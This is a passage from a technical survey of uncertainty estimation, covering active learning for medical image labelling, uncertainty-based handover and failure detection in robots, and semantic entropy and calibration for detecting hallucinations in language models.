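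Kirsch, van Amersfoort and Gal (2019), in *BatchBALD*, therefore score the batch as a whole, by the mutual information between the weights and all $b$ labels together:

$$I(y_1, \dots, y_b;\, w \mid x_1, \dots, x_b, D)$$

Comparing every possible batch would take far too long, so BatchBALD starts with the highest-scoring image and repeatedly adds the one that raises the joint score the most. Kirsch and colleagues proved that a batch built this way has at least 63% of the best possible score.

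To test the method on duplicates, the researchers copied every handwritten digit so that the pool contained three versions of each, with slight noise added. With batches of 10, BALD did worse than random selection, while BatchBALD did well. On a harder collection of letters and digits with 47 classes, BatchBALD beat both BALD and random selection. BALD still did not beat random selection, even though the researchers had added no duplicates and used batches of only five.

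On the ordinary digits, BatchBALD needed a median of 200 labels to reach 95% accuracy, and BALD needed 250. In the 2017 paper, BALD needed 335. Kirsch and colleagues attribute this improvement to differences in the network's design, training settings and retraining. The improvement of 85 labels is larger than the 50 that BatchBALD saved over BALD. Better training might also reduce the 835 labels that random selection needed in 2017, so the savings reported that year partly depend on how well the researchers trained their network.

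BatchBALD's advantage over BALD was smaller with a pretrained network. Kirsch and colleagues adapted VGG16 to a large collection of everyday photographs. The network needed 1,170 labels to reach 59% accuracy with BatchBALD and 1,330 with BALD, a saving of 12%, compared with 20% on the digits. The two tasks differ in other ways too, so pretraining is only one possible reason for the smaller saving.

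Kirsch and colleagues warn that neither BALD nor BatchBALD works well when some classes are much more common than others in the test data, because both select images for learning about all classes, regardless of how often each occurs. This is a further limitation for medicine, where most screening images show healthy people. BatchBALD's joint score also takes a lot of computation for large batches. Ten images with ten possible classes each have ten billion combinations of labels, so Kirsch and colleagues estimate the score from a sample of them. Rubashevskii, Kotova and Panov (2023), in *Scalable Batch Acquisition for Deep Bayesian Active Learning*, proposed an approximation for such batches that needs less computation.

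### When a label is informative about the wrong thing

A label can provide a lot of information about the weights without improving any prediction that a doctor needs. Suppose the skin archive also contains photographs of tattoos. For one tattoo, networks A and C predict "malignant" with certainty, and B and D predict "benign". Its label would rule out two of the four networks, so its BALD score is 1 bit, the highest possible with two classes.

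The clinic, however, wants to classify lesions like lesion 1, which networks A and B predict is malignant and C and D predict is benign. The specialist's label for the tattoo would rule out either A and C or B and D. In both cases, the two remaining networks still disagree about lesion 1, so its prediction stays at 50/50.

Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning*, therefore proposed the expected predictive information gain, or EPIG. It measures how much information an image's label $y$ provides about the label $y_*$ of another image $x_*$, averaged over images of the kind that the network will meet in use:

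$$\mathrm{EPIG}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x_*}\big[\, I(y;\, y_* \mid x, x_*)\,\big]$$

If the clinic sees only lesions like lesion 1, the tattoo has an EPIG of zero. *When, Where, How* (2026), which adapts EPIG to pretrained models for data in tables, states that, for one target input, the information is zero exactly when no possible label would change the prediction.

A large pool makes BALD's weakness worse because it contains more obscure images. In an artificial two-class problem with 100,000 unlabelled points, Bickford Smith and colleagues found that BALD chose points at the extremes and did far worse than random selection, while EPIG did well. The pool came from the same distribution as the test points, so BALD can fail even when the two match.

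The pattern was similar with handwritten digits. When the task was to tell 1s from 7s but the pool contained all ten digits, EPIG had a very large advantage over BALD. The advantage was smaller when all ten digits mattered. EPIG also did well when the researchers used images from the pool in place of known target images, which is useful for hospitals that can't describe their future patients exactly. But the researchers didn't test it on medical images, and EPIG generally takes more computation than BALD for classification.

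Bickford Smith and colleagues also cite a 2021 study by Karamcheti and colleagues on answering questions about pictures. BALD did not beat random selection on uncurated pools until the researchers removed a substantial amount of material. Someone has to do that sorting, which reduces the savings from active learning.

### A harder test in three dimensions

In segmentation, a specialist outlines organs or tumours instead of naming one class per image. Outlining three-dimensional scans takes so much work that active learning should save labels there if it does anywhere. Lüth, Traub and colleagues (2025) report in *nnActive* that earlier studies disagreed about whether it does. Most of those studies had used only one to three datasets and compared active learning with a weak form of random selection.

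In most scans, the structures of interest occupy a small part of the volume, so many randomly chosen small blocks, or patches, contain only background, from which a network learns little about those structures. Lüth and colleagues compared active learning with foreground-aware random selection, which improves on purely random selection and also requires no uncertainty estimate. In one version, about two-thirds of the patches are centred on a randomly chosen structure or its border, and the rest are completely random.

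They trained more than 7,500 networks on scans of abdominal organs, kidneys with tumours, hearts and the hippocampus, a small structure in the brain. For each dataset they set low, medium and high labelling budgets, between 100 and 2,500 patches in total. Five of the selection methods used uncertainty estimates from ensembles of five networks. These included maximum entropy, BALD and versions that add random noise to the scores to make the selection more varied.

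All five methods beat plain random selection, but none reliably beat foreground-aware random selection. Much of their advantage evidently came from finding patches that contained foreground, similar to how BALD found more of the rare melanomas.

The results varied with the type of scan:

- **Kidneys:** Active learning helped. Foreground-aware selection showed the network too little of the varied background, so it marked tumours and kidneys where there were none. The uncertainty estimates selected exactly those background areas.
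- **Hippocampus:** Active learning helped here too. The difficulty is drawing the border between the front and back parts, where uncertainty is high.
- **Heart:** There was little difference overall.
- **Abdominal organs:** Random strategies generally beat every active learning method. The methods that chose by uncertainty kept selecting similar patches, and the network sometimes failed completely on small organs such as the adrenal glands.

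Small budgets were the hardest for active learning. A network trained on few patches assigns high uncertainty to many similar ones, so maximum entropy and BALD wasted much of the budget on similar patches. Adding noise helped at this stage but was a disadvantage with larger budgets. Foreground-aware selection performed well overall across the rounds, but most active learning methods had overtaken it by the last one.

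Counting patches also exaggerates the savings. A specialist can dismiss an empty patch at a glance but has to trace every border in a patch full of organs. Maximum entropy was the best active learning method overall, but it chose so much foreground that it probably required the most work per patch. Lüth and colleagues used the number of foreground voxels, the three-dimensional counterparts of pixels, as a substitute for measuring specialists' time.

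The comparison may somewhat favour foreground-aware selection, because the simulation already contained every structure's position. In practice, someone would have to find each structure before outlining it. Lüth and colleagues reply that outlining takes most of the effort. Their reply is convincing for a kidney, which is always in roughly the same place, but less so for a small tumour that could be anywhere in the body.

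### How many labels the newest methods save

The same research group responded to these results with a new method in *Finally Outshining the Random Baseline* (Lüth, Traub and colleagues, 2026). The method still uses predictive entropy as the score, with two changes to address the neglect of small organs and the repeated patches.

First, they divide about two-thirds of each batch equally among the classes. For each class $c$, they multiply the uncertainty $u(x)$ by the predicted probability of that class:

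$$u_c(x) = p_c(x)\, u(x)$$

A patch with an uncertainty of 0.8 bits and a 30% chance of containing an adrenal gland scores 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 for that gland. It is ranked only against other patches that might contain an adrenal gland, not against the far more numerous patches of liver.

Second, they add random noise to the scores and reduce its strength from 1 in the first round to 0.01 in the last. This makes the early batches varied, while the later ones contain mostly images that are still difficult for the network.

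They tested the method in 24 combinations of dataset, budget and patch size. It was the only one that generally beat foreground-aware random selection, with statistically significant gains in segmentation quality, and it chose patches no less efficiently, as measured by the amount of foreground. They then applied it to four new datasets with settings fixed in advance and report that it worked on those too. This is the best evidence so far that uncertainty can reduce the number of labels needed for three-dimensional scans. But the group designed both the benchmark and the method, and their main comparison ranks methods by quality, which doesn't translate directly into a number of labels saved.

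The 2025 study also found that choosing images in smaller batches and retraining more often improved the results, particularly for maximum entropy and BALD, and never made them significantly worse. Training each network for longer led to better selections, which raised the final segmentation score by up to 2.3 points on a 100-point scale. Both changes use more computation to save the specialist's time.

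*Foundation Model-Enabled Efficient Data Sampling (FEEDS)* (2026) reports that, on whole-body cancer scans, a network trained on 30% of the labels segmented tumours as well as one trained on all the labels. The method selects the scans that differ most from those already labelled, based on features computed by a large pretrained model rather than on uncertainty. It also beat random selection, but the 70% saving is relative to labelling every scan. If random selection had needed 40% of the labels for the same quality, for example, the method would have needed only a quarter fewer labels than random selection.

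Outside medicine, *Stream-Based Active Learning with Cooperative Neural Networks for Data-Efficient Partial Inverse Design* (2026) compares active learning with random selection for designing the seals around car windows. To explain 96% of the variation in the results, the network needed 15,000 actively selected labels or 30,000 random ones. Active learning also halved the number of labels needed to explain 97%. At its most efficient point, with about 76,000 labels, active learning had a higher average absolute error than the best random selection (0.063 against 0.050) but a lower squared error. Squared error gives more weight to large mistakes, so active learning seems to have reduced the largest errors while making typical ones slightly worse. Its benefit therefore depends on which errors the user most needs to avoid.

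These figures don't support a single estimate of the savings for medical images. Uncertainty-based selection can cut labeling by half or more, but it is unlikely to help when the budget is small, the pool is full of duplicates or irrelevant images, or a simple rule already finds the structures of interest. A hospital can't easily check which case applies to its own scans, because comparing two methods means paying specialists to label the images each one selects. That would spend the money active learning was supposed to save.

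## Robots: asking for help and learning from fewer demonstrations

A robot's actions affect what data it collects, whereas a hospital's archive contains the same scans whichever ones a network selects for labelling. If a delivery robot drifts half a metre to the left, its camera may record a stretch of wall that appeared in no demonstration. Its next steering command is then less reliable, and it may drift further. A person has to provide a demonstration or correction, which usually takes longer than naming a lesion in a scan. A mistake can also damage the robot or its surroundings before anyone corrects it.

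In imitation learning, a person steers the robot or moves its arm by remote control, and a network called the policy learns to produce the same action in the same situation. Training on a fixed set of recordings, known as behaviour cloning, gives the policy few examples of how to recover from mistakes, because a skilled person makes few. The DAgger algorithm, from *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010), instead lets the policy act during training. It records what an expert would have done in the situations the policy reached, adds these corrections to the training data, and repeats. Its first tests included a racing game and Super Mario Bros., where a crash does no damage. Because a real robot can do damage, it also needs a rule for when the policy may act.

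### Handing over control when policies disagree

Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2017), in *DropoutDAgger*, used the spread of dropout passes for this rule. A year later, in *EnsembleDAgger* (2018), they used an ensemble of policies instead. The robot carries out the policies' average action $\bar{a}$ only if

$$\sigma^2 \le \chi \quad \text{and} \quad \lVert \bar{a} - a_{\text{expert}} \rVert^2 \le \tau$$

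Here $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the policies' actions, $a_{\text{expert}}$ is the expert's action, and engineers choose the thresholds $\chi$ and $\tau$. If either condition fails, the expert's action goes to the motors. After each run, the expert's actions are added to the training data and all the policies are retrained.

Suppose five policies output steering angles of 9, 10, 10, 10 and 11 degrees. Their variance is 0.4, so the robot can probably steer by itself. In an unfamiliar corridor, they output −20, −15, 10, 10 and 15 degrees. The average is 0, which none of the policies output, and the variance is 210. If the expert also happens to drive straight ahead, a rule that only compares the robot's action with the expert's would let the robot act, even though the high variance shows that their agreement is a coincidence.

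Menda and colleagues saw the same effect when they trained policies to balance a simulated pendulum. The variance condition let the policies act in situations similar to the training data. The comparison with the expert also let them act in scattered, often dangerous situations where they agreed with the expert by chance. On the half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, the variance condition produced better policies for the same loss of performance during training.

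These experiments used computer programs as the experts and measured safety and learning, but not human effort. *CubeDAgger* (2025) notes that the method needs the expert's action at every time step. A human expert would therefore have to steer continuously, even while the robot acted by itself.

The variance condition also treats unfamiliar situations as dangerous and familiar ones as safe. This is reasonable if experts keep well away from danger, but some tasks require them to go near it. A feeding robot has to bring a spoon close to a person's mouth at every meal. The policies may agree closely there because they were trained on many examples of it, yet a small error could hurt someone. Menda and colleagues call such situations bottlenecks and acknowledge that their rule does not handle them.

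### How much human effort the robot saves

*ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) added the risk of failure as a second reason to request help. A separate network estimates the chance that the robot will complete the task from its current situation, giving less weight to later success. The risk is one minus this estimate. The robot asks a person to take over if either the policies' variance or the risk is too high. The person hands control back only when the robot's proposed action is close to their own and the risk has fallen below a stricter limit, which prevents control from switching back and forth.

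The operator sets the thresholds by choosing a budget. With a budget of 1%, each threshold is the value exceeded in 1% of the situations visited so far. In a simulated task, high variance triggered takeovers at 1.15% of time steps and high risk at 0.79%, a total of almost twice the budget.

Ten people tested the method by supervising three simulated robots that had to thread a ring over a peg, and played a card-matching game between requests for help. Hoque and colleagues compared ThriftyDAgger with three other methods. SafeDAgger and LazyDAgger request help when they predict that the robot's action would differ from the human's. With HG-DAgger, the person watches all the robots and decides when to intervene.

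| Method | Takeovers | Human actions | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 10.6 | 198.0 | 5.1 |
| SafeDAgger | 22.1 | 234.1 | 3.0 |
| LazyDAgger | 10.0 | 219.5 | 5.1 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 7.9 | 179.4 | 9.2 |

ThriftyDAgger needed 18% fewer human actions than LazyDAgger. Since the robots also completed more tasks, the number of human actions per completed task fell from about 43 to 20. Participants found 33 pairs of cards with ThriftyDAgger and 21 with LazyDAgger. The study was small and the number of human actions varied a lot between participants, so the difference in completed tasks is better evidence than the 18% reduction in human actions.

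When a single robot learned the same task, ThriftyDAgger needed 43.6 human actions per successful training episode, compared with 13.2 for LazyDAgger, but only 0.88 takeovers, compared with 1.46. Hoque and colleagues count the delay from each takeover as part of the burden on the person. By that measure, ThriftyDAgger saves effort over LazyDAgger only if the delay takes as much of the person's time as about 52 actions. This is plausible for someone who has to stop cooking to help a robot, but not for someone already holding the controls.

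The additional work produced a better policy. Without help after training, the robot succeeded in 73 of 100 attempts with ThriftyDAgger, 57 with HG-DAgger and 48 with LazyDAgger. Behaviour cloning reached only 24, although it received extra demonstrations with about as many human actions as the interactive methods used on average. Corrections in the right situations therefore improved the policy more than extra ordinary demonstrations did. Removing either the variance or the risk criterion lowered ThriftyDAgger's result to 49. ThriftyDAgger may owe some of its lead over LazyDAgger to having learned from more human actions.

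The advantage was smaller on a physical surgical robot that had to route a cable around four pegs. ThriftyDAgger succeeded in 12 of 15 attempts and HG-DAgger in 10, with a similar number of human actions.

### Exploring with an uncertain model of the world

A robot can also learn by trial and error, without demonstrations, but it has to experience some collisions to learn which actions cause them. In *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance*, Kahn, Villaflor and colleagues (2017) made robots move slowly wherever their collision predictions were uncertain, so that early collisions would be gentle.

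An ensemble with dropout predicts a raw collision score $f$ for each possible manoeuvre, and the method adds the spread of the predictions to their average before converting the result into a probability:

$$\tilde{P} = \frac{1}{1+\exp\big(-(\mathbb{E}[f] + \lambda\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}[f]})\big)}$$

The planner multiplies this probability by the square of the speed to get the expected penalty for a collision. Suppose the average score is −3 and $\lambda$ is 1. The cautious probability is then 6% in a familiar corridor, where the standard deviation is 0.2, and 50% in an unfamiliar one, where the standard deviation is 3. To keep the expected penalty the same, the robot would have to drive through the unfamiliar corridor at about a third of the speed.

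In tests with a model car, the method led to 13% fewer crashes above 0.6 metres per second than the same method without the uncertainty term, though each method had only two complete runs. But a robot that overestimates its uncertainty may never learn to move at full speed. Kahn and colleagues suggest this is one reason their cautious drone performed below its target.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018) used uncertainty to plan with a learned model of the world. Their method, PETS, trains five networks to predict how the robot's situation will change after each action. The planner simulates many sequences of actions with these networks, chooses the sequence with the highest average reward, carries out only its first action, and then plans again.

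Averaging the predictions protects the planner from errors in a single network. If one network predicts a reward of 10 for a plan and the other four predict 0, the average is 2. A plan for which all five predict 5 is the better choice, but a planner with only the first network might have chosen the plan with the predicted reward of 10.

On the half-cheetah, PETS needed 8 times fewer samples than Soft Actor-Critic and 125 times fewer than Proximal Policy Optimization. Neither of those learns a model of the world, so the comparison does not show how much of the reduction comes from the uncertainty estimate. Chua and colleagues did not use model uncertainty to direct exploration and left that for future work. PETS is no longer a leading method. *Practical Probabilistic Model-based Deep Reinforcement Learning by Integrating Dropout Uncertainty* (2023) reports a successor that earned nearly four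 times the average reward of PETS on a simulated walking task.

### Deciding when to ask which bowl

Some uncertainty comes from ambiguous instructions. If someone tells a robot to "place the bowl in the microwave" and the counter has a plastic bowl and a metal one, the robot can find out which one the person means by asking, but not by practicing more with bowls.

Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, proposed a method called KnowNo for deciding when to ask. It relies on a language model, a network that predicts text one piece at a time, to plan the robot's next step:

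1. The language model receives the instruction and a description of the scene, and writes four possible actions, labelled A to D. The software adds option E, "an option not listed here".
2. The language model then answers a multiple-choice question about which option is correct. Its probabilities for the five letters become the options' scores.
3. The software removes every option whose score is below a threshold.
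4. If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks a person.

The multiple-choice format avoids a problem with scoring whole sentences, whose probability depends strongly on their length.

Conformal prediction sets the threshold. Engineers collect scenarios in which they know the correct option, and calculate one minus the probability that the language model gave it. A high value therefore means that the language model considered the right answer unlikely. With $N$ scenarios and a permitted error rate of $\epsilon$, they sort these values and take the one at position

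$$\lceil (N+1)(1-\epsilon) \rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 scenarios and a permitted error rate of 10%, this is position 100 × 0.9 = 90, so they take the 90th smallest value. If it is 0.7, the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 1 − 0.7 = 0.3.

Suppose the language model gives the plastic bowl 48%, the metal bowl 37% and the other options 15% in total. Both bowls pass the threshold, so the robot asks which one to use. If the instruction had named the plastic bowl and its probability were 82%, only that option would pass and the robot would go ahead.

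The threshold works because, if the new scenario comes from the same source as the 99 old ones, its value is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all the values are ranked. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, in which case the correct option passes the threshold. This holds even if the language model's probabilities are poorly calibrated, though the robot then asks for help more often. In a kitchen task tested by Ren and colleagues, the robot needed help in 67% of cases with the language model PaLM-2L and 86% with GPT-3.5, for the same rate of correct plans.

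Tasks with several steps need a different calculation. If each of three steps independently kept the correct option 90% of the time, all three would do so only 73% of the time. Ren and colleagues therefore score each calibration sequence by the lowest probability assigned to any of its correct steps. The resulting threshold applies to every step, and the guarantee covers the whole task.

### What the guarantee leaves out

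The 90% is an average over possible calibration sets as well as new scenarios. A single set of 99 scenarios has a 1% chance of giving a true rate below about 82%. Ren and colleagues used 400 scenarios and a stricter threshold, so that the target rate holds with 99% probability for the set they drew. Labelling the 400 scenarios took about an hour and a half for single-step tasks and four hours for longer ones.

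The guarantee holds only if new scenarios resemble the calibration scenarios, so an engineer who calibrates a robot in an office kitchen can't rely on the same threshold in a workshop. The guarantee also gives every error the same weight, unlike the rule for referring mammograms. If 5% of instructions involve something dangerous, the robot could get all of them wrong and still stay within a 10% error limit.

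The person must also answer correctly, the description of the scene must be accurate, and the robot must be able to carry out the chosen action. In the kitchen test, where the target was 85%, the robot had a correct plan in 87% of cases but completed only 76% of the tasks.

In a test on sorting toy food, a robot using KnowNo asked for help in 92% of trials, even though the target success rate was only 75%. A simpler method, which kept adding options until their probabilities reached a fixed total, asked in every trial. KnowNo raised the share of tasks completed from 38% without help to 74%, but someone had to stay nearby almost all the time. The researchers had deliberately hidden some of the person's preferences, so a robot with clearer instructions would probably ask less often.

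Ren and colleagues also tried an ensemble made by prompting one language model 20 times with different examples. It did well when they allowed more errors. But in some scenarios none of the 20 answers was correct, so the right option had a probability of zero and the robot could not include it in its question. The method also needed 20 times as much computation.

### Detecting a failure while the robot works

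KnowNo chooses from a short list of actions, whereas a vision-language-action model turns camera images and an instruction directly into movements. According to *SAFE* (2025), these models succeed in 80–90% of attempts at tasks from their training but only 30–60% at new ones. Recent work therefore tries to detect when an attempt is failing, so that the robot can stop or ask a person for help.

SAFE trains a small additional network on the model's internal features from successful and failed attempts. At each moment, this network outputs a failure score, and an alarm goes off if the score exceeds a threshold. The threshold changes during the task because scores also change during normal operation.

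Averaged over four simulated tests, the better version of SAFE reached an AUROC of 0.78 on new tasks, compared with 0.74 for the best alternative. Measures that used the probabilities the model assigned to its outputs reached 0.54 to 0.62, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

A detector with an AUROC of 0.78 still misses many failures when its false alarm rate is kept tolerable. Calculated on the assumption that the scores of successful and failed attempts follow normal distributions of equal width, it would catch about 42% of failures while interrupting 10% of successful attempts. A detector with an AUROC of 0.62 would catch about 19% at the same false alarm rate. For a robot that fails at 40 of 100 new tasks, the better detector would catch about 17 failures, miss 23 and raise 6 false alarms.

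The guarantee for these detectors is also weaker than KnowNo's. Engineers set the threshold using successful attempts, and conformal prediction then limits the share of new successful attempts that trigger an alarm. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) and *FailureSpot* (2026) use the same approach. The guarantee doesn't limit the share of failures that the detector misses, so even a detector that never raised an alarm would satisfy it.

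Even the limit on false alarms depends on new attempts resembling those used to set the threshold. SAFE sets its threshold on familiar tasks and applies it to new ones, where attempts may look different. *SAFECAST* (2026) tries to make detectors more robust to such changes by including altered conditions in training and calibration. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) omits the correction for the size of the calibration set, so it describes its error level as approximate.

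SAFE also needs examples of failure. For its tests on a real robot, the researchers collected 30 failed attempts at each of 13 tasks. Collecting failures this way could be dangerous with a heavier robot. *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by combining two warning signs that require no examples of failure. The first is how unusual the model's internal features are, measured by the Mahalanobis distance, which is also used to detect unfamiliar photographs. The second is inconsistency between successive predictions. The model predicts a sequence of movements, carries out the first part and then predicts again, so the two sequences overlap. If the overlapping parts repeatedly differ, the robot is probably failing.

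An alarm goes off if either sign exceeds its threshold. This catches more kinds of failure, but the false alarms add up. If each sign alone interrupts 5% of successful attempts, the two together can interrupt up to 10%.

Seligmann and colleagues tested the method on six real tasks, with about 80 attempts for each policy. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of failures caught, and is 1 for a perfect detector. The combined method scored 1.00 for one robot model on a kitchen task, but 0.63 for another model on a task with cups. On a task with blocks, the second model's changes of plan alone scored 0.95, and adding the feature distance lowered the score to 0.81. An operator would therefore need to test the detector on the robot's actual tasks.

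An alarm must also come early enough to be useful. In two of SAFE's examples on a real robot, the alarm came only after the robot had frozen or an object had slipped from its gripper. An alarm that late could still prompt a person to restart the task, but it could not prevent damage such as a dropped glass breaking.

The person would also benefit from knowing what went wrong. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) tested whether a detector could identify the type of failure on a real robot. One version was right in 54.3% of cases on familiar tasks but only 21.7% on new ones, close to the 20% expected from guessing. A person responding to an alarm on a new task would still have to find the cause.

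## Language models: telling a guess from knowledge

A language model writes its answers in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one. These probabilities were easy to use in the kitchen robot because its language model only had to choose a letter from A to E. But a language model answers ordinary questions in whole sentences, and the probability of a sentence depends on its wording as well as on the fact it states.

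Suppose a model answers "What is the capital of France?" with "Paris" 40% of the time, "It's Paris" 35% of the time and "The capital is Paris" 25% of the time. The entropy over these three sentences is 1.56 bits, almost the maximum for three options, although the model never names another city.

The opposite mistake is also possible. Suppose a model writes a ten-token sentence about someone's birthday. Nine tokens follow from the question and the rules of grammar and have a probability of 99% each, but the month has a probability of only 10%. Engineers often average the logarithms of the token probabilities so that long sentences don't look less certain than short ones. Here the average corresponds to 79% per token, so the sentence looks fairly certain even though the month is a wild guess.

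A high probability for the decisive word shows only that the word is likely in text of this kind, so a model can assign a popular misconception a higher probability than the truth. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes that wrong answers do not always come from random guessing, and that a confident answer can still be wrong.

### Counting meanings instead of sentences

Asking a language model the same question several times can reveal that it is guessing. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to respond only if it knew. It gave three different dates, "03-07" (3 July or 7 March), 15 June and 1 January. All were wrong, as his birthday is in autumn.

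Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, turned this kind of check into a measure. The team, which included Gal, wanted to detect what they call confabulations, answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, so that a different random draw would have produced a different answer. One model, asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, sometimes named the right variant of a protein and sometimes the wrong one. Their method has three steps:

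1. Sample several answers to the same question. Farquhar and colleagues used ten.
2. Group the answers that mean the same. Two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question, so "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" form one group. A second language model judges this.
3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group, and calculate the entropy over the groups.

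Some companies don't disclose their models' token probabilities. In that case the share of answers in each group can replace its probability. If $n_k$ of $N$ answers fall into group $k$, the semantic entropy is

$$H = -\sum_{k} \frac{n_k}{N} \log_2 \frac{n_k}{N}$$

Suppose someone asks when a bridge opened, and eight of ten sampled answers give 1932, one gives 1930 and one gives 1934. The entropy is about 0.92 bits, with 0.26 from the large group and 0.33 from each single answer. If the answers split 4/3/3, the entropy is about 1.57 bits. Ten identical answers give 0 bits, and ten different ones give the maximum, 3.32. *HalluScan* (2026), a benchmark of hallucination detectors, divides by this maximum, so the two splits score 0.28 and 0.47. With a threshold of 1.2 bits, a chatbot would answer in the first case and either decline or look the date up in the second.

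Semantic entropy is a predictive entropy over meanings, computed from samples of a single model, so it can't separate data uncertainty from model uncertainty, as Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge. If someone asks for the capital of Georgia, a model might answer Tbilisi half the time and Atlanta the other half. The entropy is 1 bit even if the model has learned both facts perfectly, because the question is ambiguous.

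The grouping can also go wrong. When asked about the launch of a television service, LLaMA 2 sometimes gave the full date, 1 October 1998, and sometimes only the year. The second model put these in separate groups, which raised the entropy, so the method wrongly marked a correct answer as a confabulation.

### How well it detected wrong answers

Farquhar and colleagues tested six models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families on five sets of questions, covering trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, real Google searches and arithmetic problems. Some of the questions came with passages, which they withheld because the models made too few mistakes to study when they had them. For each question they graded one answer, generated with little randomness, and checked whether the entropy of ten other answers predicted an error.

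Averaged over the 30 combinations of model and question set, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.790. Entropy computed without grouping the answers by meaning reached 0.691, so the grouping accounted for about a third of semantic entropy's gain over random guessing. The wrong answers included errors of every kind, so the test didn't measure confabulation alone. The models date from 2023, so these figures are evidence about the method more than about present systems.

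Longer texts need another step, because a model that writes a biography several times may cover the person's family in one version and their career in the next, and this difference doesn't show whether either version is true. Farquhar and colleagues therefore split 21 biographies by GPT-4 into 150 factual claims. For each claim, a language model wrote questions that the claim would answer. GPT-4 answered each question three more times, and the score was the entropy across these answers and the original claim. This score detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 directly whether they were likely to be true.

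Measuring semantic entropy takes considerable computation. Ten answers take ten runs of the model, and if they all differ in meaning, grouping them takes up to 45 comparisons, each in both directions. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) proposes a Bayesian estimate that needs much less computation. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) avoids repeated sampling by training a simple linear function to predict semantic entropy from the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer.

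### When the same error comes back every time

If a model gives the same false answer ten times, the semantic entropy of its answers is zero, just as it would be for a fact the model has learned well. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not help with misconceptions from the training data or with systematic errors of reasoning. More samples don't help, because the measure depends only on the model's own distribution of answers. Exposing the error requires an outside source, such as a database.

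A later experiment suggests how often this happens. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested a simpler check on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. Each model answered twice and then judged whether its two answers were consistent. It gave the first answer if they were and abstained if they weren't. The error rates below are calculated from the paper's accuracy figures and from a score it reports that subtracts wrong answers from right ones.

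| Model | Right, no check | Wrong, no check | Right, with check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The check removed about two-thirds of the errors for three of the models, but only a third for Claude Opus 4.5. It also removed between 8% and 27% of the right answers. The remaining errors were not all stable, since two draws can agree by chance, and ten would have caught more. An operator who relies on consistency should still expect a substantial share of false answers to pass.

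### Stated confidence and trained probes

A user can also ask the model how sure it is. According to a web summary of OpenAI's *SimpleQA* test, models stated higher percentages for answers that were more often right, but all of them overstated their confidence, though larger models did so less. When researchers asked each question 100 times, the frequency of an answer roughly matched its accuracy for o1-preview, an early reasoning model. This evidence is thin, since it comes from a secondary source and concerns models from 2024, but it suggests that how often a model repeats an answer can be a better guide to whether the answer is right than the percentage the model states.

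A related method, called P(True), gives the model several of its own answers, prompts it to judge whether the main one is true or false, and uses the probability of the token for "true" as the confidence score. In the comparison by Farquhar and colleagues, it had an AUROC of 0.698, even with a few solved examples in the prompt. It improved with model size, so the gap between it and semantic entropy may be smaller for the much larger models of 2026.

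These probabilities are more reliable before a model's final training than after it. In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. Its training error is the negative log-likelihood, which is lowest on average when the predicted probabilities match the actual frequencies. Kalai and colleagues argue that minimizing this error tends to produce calibration. If multiplying the probabilities of all high-probability statements by some factor would lower the error, training has not yet reached the minimum, and a flexible model can still make that adjustment.

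Companies then fine-tune the model to give helpful answers, often with reinforcement learning, which rewards whole answers and, unlike pretraining, has no built-in tendency to make the model's probabilities accurate. OpenAI published calibration plots of GPT-4 from before and after this stage, which Kalai and colleagues reprint. The pretrained model was well calibrated, but the fine-tuned model was less well calibrated. The plots cover multiple-choice questions, where each option is one letter, so differences in wording can't explain the change.

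Probes use the model's activations instead of its words. Farquhar and colleagues trained one to predict from the final activations whether an answer would be right. Its average AUROC was 0.687, and it did worse when the training and test questions came from different sets. Training such a probe requires questions with known answers, but in principle it can learn to recognise errors that the model repeats every time. A probe trained to predict semantic entropy doesn't need known answers, but it presumably misses repeated errors, as semantic entropy itself does.

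### Why training leaves models guessing

Kalai and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, explain invented answers in two stages. The first is pretraining, which produces errors even when the training text contains no false statements. Suppose the text contains 1,000 statements of people's birthdays, and 200 of them are about people whose birthday appears only once. By an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing, about 20% of further birthday statements would be about people whose birthday never appeared in the text. A calibrated model still writes such statements at that rate, but it has to guess the date, so it is wrong in 364 of 365 cases. Kalai and colleagues therefore expect at least 20% of the model's birthday statements to be wrong.

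Their more general result compares writing with judging. Consider the task of sorting statements into valid and invalid, where half the test cases are real statements and half are random errors. A language model can do this by accepting every statement to which it gives more than a certain probability. If $\mathcal{V}$ is the set of valid statements and $\mathcal{E}$ the set of errors, then

$$\text{error rate in writing} \ge 2 \times \text{error rate in judging} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta$$

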